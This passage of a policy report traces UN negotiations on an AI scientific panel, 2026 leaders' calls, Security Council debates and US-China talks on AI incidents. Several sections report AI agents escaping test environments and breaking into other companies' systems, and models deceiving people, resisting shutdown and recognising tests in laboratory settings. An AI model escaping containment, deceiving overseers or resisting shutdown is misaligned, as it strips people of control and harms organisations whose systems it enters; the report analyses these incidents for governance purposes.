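The Panel's task became narrower early on. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which preceded the first draft, proposed that the Panel watch for emerging developments, offer "early warnings" on fast-moving technologies and initiate some research of its own. The first draft omitted the early warnings but let the Panel undertake analysis. The business group ICC (2025) objected to that wording and wanted a clear statement that the Panel would do no new research and would only distil existing knowledge. The next version referred to existing research. This change matches the ICC's request, though governments may have wanted it for their own reasons.

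The word "non-prescriptive" appeared on 4 June in the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). It is unclear who asked for it. Earlier drafts had not expressly granted a power to make recommendations, and the new word ruled out reading one into the text.

The best-documented dispute was about how much control governments should have over the scientists. The Group of 77 (2025), a bloc of 134 developing countries that spoke jointly with China, wanted government representatives to form a plenary and elect the Panel's leaders. It "strongly" rejected the selection committee that the elements paper had proposed. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke (2026), the bloc's former negotiator, recalls that the richer countries fervently opposed any channel through which governments might influence the Panel.

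The first revision was an attempt to combine these positions. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), it proposed a permanent Plenary on AI as a subsidiary body of the General Assembly. The Plenary would have discussed the Panel's work and elected half of a 20-member appointment committee, with the Secretary-General choosing the other half. The next revision, three weeks later, dropped both the Plenary and the committee, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

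The loss of the Plenary matters for plans for a global authority because the Plenary would have been a permanent body of governments dealing only with AI. It would have had no power over companies, but the Assembly could have given it more tasks later. Without it, the Panel is freer from politics, but governments have no permanent UN body for negotiating about AI between the yearly Dialogues.

The second revision satisfied few people. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, complained in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that it gave states too much control over appointments and outsiders too small a role in the Dialogue. The group also reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support the draft and wanted more help for developing countries. The third revision, of 24 June, added a paragraph on that help and a reference to building "capacity in high-performance computing".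 The bloc probably won those additions, since it called capacity-building its first priority when the Assembly adopted the text.

Negotiators changed the Dialogue's outcome in almost every version. The second revision replaced the planned declaration with a chapter on AI in the Compact review. The third went further and provided for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance. In July, the fourth replaced that with negotiations on a declaration. The adopted text provides only for consultations on common understandings.

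The Group of 77 had wanted the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations, shared governance frameworks or mechanisms for cooperation. Others feared that negotiating a text would take over the meeting. The ICC wanted participants to exchange experience without arguing over wording, and Global Partners Digital wanted to avoid outcomes that states negotiated alone. Even the strongest version would have produced a non-binding text, so the change ruled out only a statement of shared principles.

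No draft had proposed to include military AI, so negotiators made an existing limit explicit rather than removing a power. The second revision referred to the Compact's non-military scope, and the third stated that the resolution "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The adopted wording also applies this limit to the activities of the two bodies. Global Partners Digital warned that the wording could exclude systems with both civilian and military uses.

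States discuss military AI elsewhere in the UN. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that a committee of the General Assembly approved two resolutions on it in November 2025 by large majorities, despite opposition from the United States and Russia. The Security Council also took up AI and international security in September 2026. The missing military mandate therefore partly reflects a division of labour. But a cap like MIRI's covers both companies and armed forces, so it would need one body that looks at both, which the UN does not have.

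Several governments explained their positions when the Assembly adopted the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the EU had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. The Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility did not mean it was willing to give up its priorities, including a clear outcome for the Dialogue. Iran said that the selection of experts must remain under member states' authority, according to Rahimi-Midani. China mentioned its recent proposal for an international AI cooperation organization.

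### The American vote against the Panel

The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote. In September 2025, however, five months before his similar remark in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios told a UN meeting that the US government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Assembly launched the Dialogue the next day.

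More than 2,600 people applied for the Panel's 40 seats. When Guterres sent his list to the Assembly, the United States demanded a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026, members approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

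The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), she urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that she also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the panel's selection had lacked transparency.

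The Panel has no authority over AI. It cannot regulate companies, and the resolution forbids it even to recommend that governments do so. An administration that regards even this body as overreach would be very unlikely to accept UN inspectors in American data centres. It could still make an agreement with a few chosen countries. The delegate said that the United States would support cooperation among "like-minded nations", though the cooperation she described was meant to encourage AI development.

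Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but abstained because the expert whom Russia nominated had links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

### The preliminary report

The Panel elected as its co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The resolution did not say how the members should choose evidence, review drafts or settle disagreements, so they had to decide this themselves. They formed seven working groups, met in person in Madrid in April and wrote their first report in about six weeks. Each group could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, as Bengio explained in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

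The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. The Panel warned that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026). In the release, Bengio says science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

At a United Nations press conference that day, co-chair Bengio said that researchers know of no technical method that guarantees AI will follow instructions, norms or laws, and that evidence of deceptive behaviour is growing. His co-chair, Ressa, added that AI systems had deceived people and resisted being shut down in laboratory tests. These tests do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they undermine the assumption that a developer can always switch a model off.

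Part of the problem is that AI models are hard to evaluate. Fudan University's summary explains that models may have memorized public test questions or may recognize that they are being tested, and that companies know things about their systems that outsiders do not. The Panel said that continuous monitoring, incident reporting and more independent testing are needed. This is close to advice, though the Panel's members say they are laying out facts and options.

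Ressa also reported that some developers had begun to hold back models that crossed the thresholds they had promised at Seoul to set for themselves, but that nobody outside the companies verifies them. She said restraint on the most powerful systems "depends on developer goodwill".

The Panel also documented how few actors control the technology. The United States has about 75% of the computing capacity in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries together have 10%. This gives most governments a reason to seek more computing power of their own, but it also means that an agreement between the United States and China would cover 90% of that capacity.

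Bengio discussed superintelligence only as one possible future. He said that AI already writes most of the code for new models at leading companies, and that each generation might speed up the design of the next. Progress could also stop within months, he said, though he saw no evidence of a plateau. He wanted governments to prepare for both possibilities, but said they were not ready for the faster one.

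This creates what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to act well, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may act too late. Someone who wants a halt can cite the dilemma as a reason to act early, while someone who doubts the danger can reply that uncertainty is also a poor basis for restricting a useful technology. The Panel does not say who is right.

The report lists the risks of chemical and biological misuse and the effectiveness of governance tools among the subjects on which the evidence is still too thin. The need for consensus also shaped the report. Ressa told the General Assembly that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", and that governments should read the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

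### Doubts about the Panel's independence

The Panel's only asset is its credibility, so it has to be able to show that it is independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the first report leaves open how the Panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. They consider this question more fundamental than the report's findings.

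Some of the reasons for concern are public. Oweke doubts that the Panel can avoid industry influence and reports that four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. The report's donors include the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. Spain also helped run the negotiations and offered to host the first in-person meeting.

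None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. Excluding everyone with an industry job would also have deprived the Panel of people who know how companies build advanced models, which is why the ICC had argued for private-sector members. But the resolution, which requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, does not say what should happen when they have one, such as whether they must leave a working group. When the Assembly appointed the members, the United Kingdom urged them to agree on operating procedures and publish them.

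Governments decide the rules of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), review its drafts and approve its summaries, which gives them a reason to accept the results. Each assessment takes six or seven years, and an AI report on that schedule would describe models no longer in use. The AI Panel can publish every year because governments do not approve its text, but this also makes it easier for them to disown.

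### The Geneva Dialogue

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 1,000 organizations, and that there were over 3,000 participants in all. The New Delhi summit's declaration was supported by 87 countries, so many of the governments at the Dialogue had not supported it.

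Before the meeting, the United Nations (2026) announced that the organizers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. The programme had four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, the divide between countries (including access to computing power), safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026) shows that the safety theme was about making countries' different approaches compatible, which assumes that each country will keep its own.

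Bengio and Ressa presented the Panel's report on the first day. According to IISD (2026), Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. "Red lines" usually means AI uses or capabilities that everyone should prohibit, so naming them as a priority came closer to a ban than anything in the resolution. But the Secretary-General cannot propose a rule on behalf of a state.

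The meeting's formal outcome is the co-chairs' summary, which records a discussion and does not commit the 163 delegations to anything. The resolution gave them no mandate to negotiate a declaration in Geneva, so the lack of one is not evidence that talks failed. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs are responsible for the consultations on common understandings.

Oweke told Stokel-Walker that AI companies had called on governments to act together on safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed it. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who attended the Dialogue, thinks the UN should concentrate on problems that national rules cannot handle. She suggests detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. This would start work on the sixth of the Advisory Body's seven functions and would require some companies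 or governments to report their own failures.

### Assessment without access

The Panel can assess evidence, but it cannot verify what a company or government says. Suppose MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP were in force and a company published a paper on a new model. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a small piece of text) in the training data. If the company reported 20 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, the total would be 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, below the cap. If it had really used 12 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the cap.

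The Panel could do the first calculation from the paper. To find the second figure, it would need the company's training logs, or records of how long the company's chips ran and how much power they used. The resolution gives the Panel no right to see these, and no company or state has to answer its questions. Companies could volunteer the data, but those with something to hide would be the least likely to do so.

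The Panel depends on existing research, which adds a delay. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out before the Panel existed that favouring peer-reviewed work for the sake of scientific rigour leaves out the most current information held by leading developers. The figures in the July report ran only to May, and Bengio noted that companies use internal models that nobody else can examine. Ressa similarly complained that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, while everyone else sees only what developers choose to share. She suggested giving independent evaluators access that protects privacy.

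Shared evidence is still useful. A government without an AI institute can read the same assessment as the US or Chinese government instead of relying on a company's account. Negotiators who distrust each other's experts can start from findings that scientists from both countries have accepted. In *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), an account of a discussion about the new UN bodies, speakers repeatedly say the Panel's value lies in clarifying risks, opportunities and trade-offs without prescribing policy.

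The Panel also has a practical reason for not recommending policy. A journalist asked the co-chairs why they had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicize the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as a warning. Another journalist objected that climate scientists had described climate change for decades without getting governments to solve it. Bengio answered that scientists can campaign as individuals and that the Dialogue exists to discuss policy.

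Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, expert panels report to the parties at least every four years, and the parties have used their findings to tighten limits on several chemicals. The panels did not need enforcement powers because the treaty already contained limits and a way to change them. The AI Panel reports to a Dialogue that has neither, so its findings can affect a training run only if a national government or a company decides to act on them.

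### The UN bodies and the eight powers

The table compares the Compact and the resolution with the eight powers. "Postponed" means that the Advisory Body or the negotiators left an idea for later. "Never tabled" means that no published draft of the resolution contains the power.

| Power | What the UN texts provide | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban or cap | Discussion of safe and trustworthy AI | Never tabled, for civil or military AI |
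| 2. Chips | Help for developing countries to build computing capacity | Never tabled: tracking or limits on supply |
| 3. Inspection | Assessment of existing research | Postponed: an agency that monitors and verifies. Never tabled: access to companies or military sites |
| 4. Stopping | Nothing | Postponed: an agency that enforces rules. Never tabled: a power to stop a training run |
| 5. Research | Nothing | Never tabled |
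| 6. Penalties and withdrawal | Nothing | Postponed: enforcement by the agency. Never tabled: specific penalties or limits on withdrawal |
| 7. Changing rules | No technical rules to change | Struck: a permanent Plenary on AI, which might later have acquired such a task. Never tabled: the power itself |
| 8. Resumption | Nothing | Never tabled |

This section describes the agency as postponed because the Advisory Body discussed it and stated when states might need it. No government formally proposed it in the talks on the resolution. Among the postponed items, only the common understandings have a due date, which is 2027, and they do not have to address any of the eight powers.

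The Panel's future reports will describe how serious the risks have become and who controls the most capable systems. Governments could use these reports to judge whether the Advisory Body's condition for reconsidering an agency has been met. But the Panel's present mandate does not allow it to recommend creating an agency.

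## Calls for binding rules and the US-China talks of autumn 2026

States may have left the eight powers out of the earlier texts because few leaders were paying much attention to the danger. Many more were paying attention by September 2026. Over the summer, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from tests at leading companies and broken into other organizations' computers. In the General Assembly's annual debate that September, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The ten weeks that followed were too short to negotiate a treaty, but they show how governments responded after hearing the case for controls.

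### The leaders' call of 21 September

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was contacting other leaders by mid-September. He said governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, according to NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Five days later he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appears on the Finnish president's website.

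The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day. France joined later.

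The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

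Some press accounts, including Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026), describe this as a call for binding measures. The leaders did not use the word "binding", and they used "mandatory" only in their request to companies. Tests are mandatory only if someone with authority requires them. The signatories could pass laws requiring tests for models sold in their own countries, but they did not promise to. The appeal is neither a draft treaty nor a draft resolution, so it does not formally propose any of the eight powers.

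| Power | What the leaders asked for | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban or cap | Mandatory testing before release | Any limit on training; any mention of armed forces |
| 2. Chips | Nothing | Tracking and supply controls |
| 3. Inspection | Independent evaluators; an institution able to "enable verification" | A right to enter sites without the owner's consent |
| 4. Stopping | A meeting of states when AI crosses a threshold | An order to pause a run or close a facility |
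| 5. Research | Nothing | Limits on dangerous research |
| 6. Penalties and withdrawal | Nothing | Consequences for companies or states |
| 7. Changing rules | An institution able to set standards | Any duty to follow the new standards |
| 8. Resumption | Nothing | A test or a body for deciding |

The leaders came closest to the plans on the question of inspection, but "enable verification" could mean international inspectors in data centres or only an agreed method that national authorities use to check their own companies. In the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb spoke of international bodies that would monitor the verification of standards. That wording would also allow national authorities to do the checking.

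The proposal on thresholds is similarly open-ended. If evaluators found that a new model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the institution would call a meeting. The company could continue training while diplomats travelled to the meeting, which would have no power to make the company stop. Under MIRI's draft, the Technical Body could order a pause before any discussion.

Testing before release would also not have prevented the summer's best-known incident, which happened during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. In July, the company's agents broke out of their isolated test environments and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Preventing such incidents would require a second rule on how securely companies contain models during tests, which the leaders did not request.

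The signatories could not enforce a compute cap by themselves, because nearly all the largest AI clusters are in the United States and China. But the signatories include the Netherlands, home of ASML, which supplies chipmaking machines, so the group had some influence over the supply of chips and chose not to mention it.

A supporter could reply that Støre and Stubb wanted many signatures within days, and that each added detail would have meant fewer. Støre went further than the joint text when he said that the most advanced AI must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of it. That principle could justify a slowdown, but the leaders did not jointly ask for a limit on the pace.

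### What the company heads and Bengio asked for

On 22 September, António Guterres urged world leaders to regulate AI in his last address to the General Assembly as Secretary-General, as Slodkowski (2026) reports in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*. President Trump told the Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme". He compared people who warn of extinction to those who warn about global warming, and said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". Earlier that month he had called the existential threat a "hoax", according to Roytburg.

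The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, had arranged it. The French government argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The Council would have to accept some version of that argument before it could use its Chapter VII powers against a training run. But this meeting was a briefing, and France did not seek an order.

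Three company heads spoke: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman said people could lose control of the future to AI. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he asked in general terms for governments accountable to their people to shape the most important decisions, and for rival countries to cooperate as they had over earlier technologies.

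Amodei was more specific, asking governments to agree that AI must not help to build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing for misuse and loss of control, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. In an essay on 12 September, he had also asked companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. At the Council, he was in effect asking for part of the third power, inspection, and for a ban on one use. That ban would still let companies train larger models if they could keep those models from helping with biological weapons.

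Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for the strongest measure, licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Licensing reverses the usual order of regulation, because a developer needs permission before it acts and an authority can refuse. MIRI's draft has the same arrangement for mid-sized training runs. Licensing can be much weaker if each government licenses only its own companies, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to approve everything.

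Bengio also disputed the companies' claim that they are in a race none of them can leave on its own. He said the race was "the product of choices" the companies had made. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." If he is right, national law or the companies' own restraint could achieve a good deal without a treaty. But he also told the Council that none of its members could contain the threat alone.

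Some ambassadors may have suspected that the warnings were marketing, since they make the companies' products seem very powerful. Bengio acknowledged this suspicion and replied that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. The facts of the incidents support him. Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems in similar tests. However, these incidents show only that companies temporarily lost control of particular agents. Predicting a permanent loss of control over superintelligence requires a further argument.

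### How the United States and China replied

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* recounts that he had taken the same position before the Council a year earlier. The summer's incidents and the company heads' requests had not changed it.

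The test is harder to interpret than it looks, however, because Trump and Kratsios reject different steps of the argument. Trump denies that the danger exists, and a government that believes him has no reason to accept controls. Kratsios's answer is more relevant to the plans because it would apply even if the worries were reasonable. Judging by his answer, this administration would refuse a global authority for reasons besides doubt about the danger, but nobody has yet seen how an American president who accepted the danger would respond.

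China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more favourable to international rules. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) that he used his speech to call for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's risks. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for global governance and hoped for an early framework with broad support. On military AI, he said countries should avoid an arms race and humans must always make the final decision. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

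But China did not sign the leaders' call, and several of Fu's points are hard to reconcile with the eight powers. He said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, and he encouraged open-source AI, which anyone can download. An authority with MIRI's powers would have to restrict both chips and the release of capable models. Fu also criticized exclusive groups that force others to take sides, and such an authority would probably begin with a small group of countries. He did not mention a cap, inspections or a power to stop development.

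He also promoted the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which he described as the first intergovernmental organization for AI. China proposed it in 2025 and has since launched it. This shows that China will build an institution it can help to shape, but an organization for cooperation needs no right to inspect its members. China's support for UN oversight remains mostly untested, because no text under discussion would have required it to open a data centre to inspectors.

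### Britain's plan for the G20

The United Kingdom did not sign the leaders' call either, but its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of the G20 when it takes over the presidency in 2027, and would seek a single set of global standards for safe development. He agreed with the company heads that the world could not rely on them alone to prevent disaster. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement.

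The G20 includes the largest economies, among them the United States, China, India and Japan, none of which had signed the call when it appeared. It could therefore reach the countries that matter most better than the Nordic initiative could. But its leaders normally issue declarations by consensus, so the United States could block strong language, as it could in the Security Council. The group has no inspectors or permanent secretariat, so British standards adopted there would be another voluntary text unless governments also put them into national law or a treaty.

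The United States chairs the group until Britain takes over. The group's leaders were scheduled to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, so by early December their summit had not yet added anything to the commitments made that autumn.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Two days after the Council meeting, on 25 September, the United States and China agreed in Washington to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Center on International Cooperation calls the agreement "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". It fits what both governments had told the Council. Fu had asked for emergency response and cooperation across borders, and Kratsios had objected to global structures, but this agreement is bilateral.

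Roytburg notes that Trump had just begun to use "superintelligence" for AI in general, not only for AI that surpasses humans. The dialogue's name may therefore mean only "AI dialogue", and it does not show that either government accepts MIRI's account of the danger.

A notification channel can still prevent a war. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and disable a Chinese bank's computers. Officials in Beijing see an attack coming from American servers and have to decide within hours whether the US government ordered it. If Washington quickly explains what happened, names the company and offers help, Beijing has less reason to retaliate. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow served the same purpose for nuclear crises, and it worked without either side inspecting the other's missiles.

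The channel provides no verification, because each government decides what to send through it. If China secretly trained a model above an agreed cap, nothing would oblige it to disclose this, and if the channel were quiet, the United States could not tell whether there had been no incidents or some had been hidden. A false message can be worse than silence. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could say that an agent had escaped, and the other government would need the company's logs to check.

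Governments may also know too little to send a useful warning, because they depend on companies to notice and report incidents. OpenAI, for example, confirmed only later that its agents had been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a software repository. A warning could also come too late. Agents in the Hugging Face case averaged about 3,500 actions a day, so if a warning took a day to pass from a company to its government and then to another government, agents working at that rate would have carried out thousands of actions before it arrived.

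The Chernobyl nuclear accident shows how verification differs for nuclear power. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. Workers at a Swedish power station then detected the radiation, which gave Sweden evidence that did not depend on Soviet honesty and forced the Soviet government to acknowledge the accident. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of such accidents, but they left reactor inspections mostly to national authorities.

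Some AI incidents leave similar evidence abroad. The agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, so the company could reconstruct what they did. But an escape that a company contains in its own building leaves no trace outside, and neither does a large training run that goes as planned. A cap is supposed to prevent such runs. To check compliance, the two countries would need to track chips and inspect sites. They would also have to agree on what counts as an incident and how soon they must report it.

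### The guardrails reported from Shenzhen

On 19 November, reports from Shenzhen described "minimum guardrails" for AI between the United States and China, and an understanding on keeping humans in military decisions. It is unclear from the reports which systems the guardrails cover or whether they bind either government. This matters more than usual because the two governments have different aims. If they did not adopt the same written text, each could describe the guardrails at home as it liked, and neither could easily accuse the other of a breach.

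The understanding on military decisions has a precedent from November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An understanding covering military decisions in general would be much broader. It would also be close to what Fu had told the Security Council eight weeks earlier, so China would have conceded little by accepting it.

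Outsiders would find it hard to verify compliance with a rule requiring human control of weapons. After a missile strike, an investigator can often establish what the missile hit and sometimes who fired it, but cannot tell from the wreckage whether an officer studied the target or pressed a button because the software recommended it. Even perfect compliance would not limit the development of advanced AI, because a defence ministry could keep a human in charge of every weapon and still train the largest model in the world.

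The autumn talks at least involved the United States and China, the two governments with which MIRI's draft begins, and the US government was willing to deal with China on AI in the same week that it rejected global governance. The terms they reportedly agreed on include none of the eight powers. The channel could become more useful if the two governments added shared definitions and access to evidence, but each would require them to reveal something about their leading companies.

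### Rules for autonomous weapons

On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva decided to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text, and that governments left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement. Russia also resisted binding rules.

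The decision is a postponement to a set date, which makes it more credible than the UN advisers' open-ended condition for an AI agency. But the date applies only to the text, so experts could meet it in 2028 by giving governments a set of voluntary guidelines.

The forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, can produce binding law. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up a protocol, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention also has no international inspectors.

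These talks matter to plans to halt superintelligence mainly because they cover armed forces, which the Council of Europe convention, the UN panel and the UN dialogue all leave out. The talks concern weapons and how soldiers use them. A rule that a person must approve each target would not limit the size of the models an army may train, but negotiators might learn something about checking military software that could be used in a later agreement.

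On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that states should urgently negotiate a legally binding instrument, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In 2023 he had asked them to conclude one by 2026. He also asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to verify risks, and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". Like the leaders in September, he mentioned inspection but did not specify who would have to admit the inspectors.

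### The deadline for AI red lines

In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI and ways to enforce them. Three research organizations coordinated the appeal: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Its listed signatories include a former president of the UN General Assembly and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

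With less than a month left, none of the autumn's texts came close to such an agreement. The leaders' call does not list prohibited capabilities or uses. The autonomous weapons talks will last until 2028, and the guardrails reported from Shenzhen involve only two countries. Amodei asked for a ban on AI that builds biological weapons, which would have been a clear red line, but he spoke for a company and could not formally propose it on behalf of a state.

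Critics of the Call had pointed out from the start that it left the red lines undecided. Its supporters replied that a broad group first had to agree on the danger and the urgency, and that specific proposals would follow. This order was reasonable for building a coalition, but it left governments little time to define the red lines, which has to happen before anyone can enforce them. "No AI that can replicate itself" might cover any model that can copy its own files when told to, or only one that can spread across the internet against its developer's wishes. Negotiators would also have to choose a test and decide what happens to a model that fails it.

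Work on these questions will continue in 2027. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy that year. Britain will hold the G20 presidency, and the UN Dialogue will meet in New York in May. Of these, only the G20 and the UN Dialogue include both the United States and China.

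## Why states withheld these powers

International AI agreements already lacked these powers in 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, so the Trump administration's rejection of global AI governance cannot be the only reason states withheld them. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and joined the network of safety institutes, but it threatened to stay out of the Council of Europe convention over duties on private companies. No government publicly proposed a compute cap, international inspectors or an international power to stop training runs.

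China was also reluctant to discuss AI. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker who took part in the Biden administration's efforts recalls that Beijing first gave the subject "essentially a cold shoulder" because it saw growing competition in AI and resented US export controls. Beijing later agreed to talk, but according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 stalled and a two-year freeze followed. By September 2026 the positions had partly reversed, with China praising UN governance and the United States rejecting it.

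The present US position is therefore not the whole cause, though a friendlier American government might have done more in 2026 than in 2023, when the danger seemed further away. Six other explanations are plausible: national security, fear of losing a race, disagreement about the danger, doubts about verification, developing countries' wish for access to AI, and the rules of the forums. Several could be true at once, but they would lead states to accept and refuse different things.

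### National security and sovereignty

The chips that train a commercial model can also help an army plan operations or an intelligence agency analyse intercepted messages. An inspector checking that a cluster is not training a banned model may also learn how a country's best model works. MIRI concedes that its agreement could expose sensitive information. A state that let an outside body switch off its data centres would depend on that body for part of its defence.

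If this were the main reason, governments would exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies but be fairly relaxed about rules for civilian companies. They did insist on those exemptions in both the Council of Europe convention and the UN resolution, but rules for civilian companies were also the subject of one of the most contentious disputes in Strasbourg.

The Council of Europe convention exempts national security, although Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved in the talks, found that US officials wanted the treaty to cover it. The European Commission could not agree because EU governments had just insisted on keeping security out of the EU's own AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The US officials wanted security covered partly because any country might eventually join the treaty, and they expected obligations on security agencies to keep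 out states that disregard human rights, such as China.

Sovereignty therefore did shape this clause, but the states protecting it were EU members, and the treaty was among mostly friendly governments. They would probably guard it more closely against inspectors from a rival, though this is an inference, since no state has had to respond to a formal proposal for international AI inspectors.

### Fear of losing the race

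A government can believe that AI is dangerous and still refuse to slow down, because it thinks a rival's victory would be worse. Such a government would accept rules on how people use AI more readily than rules on how companies develop it.

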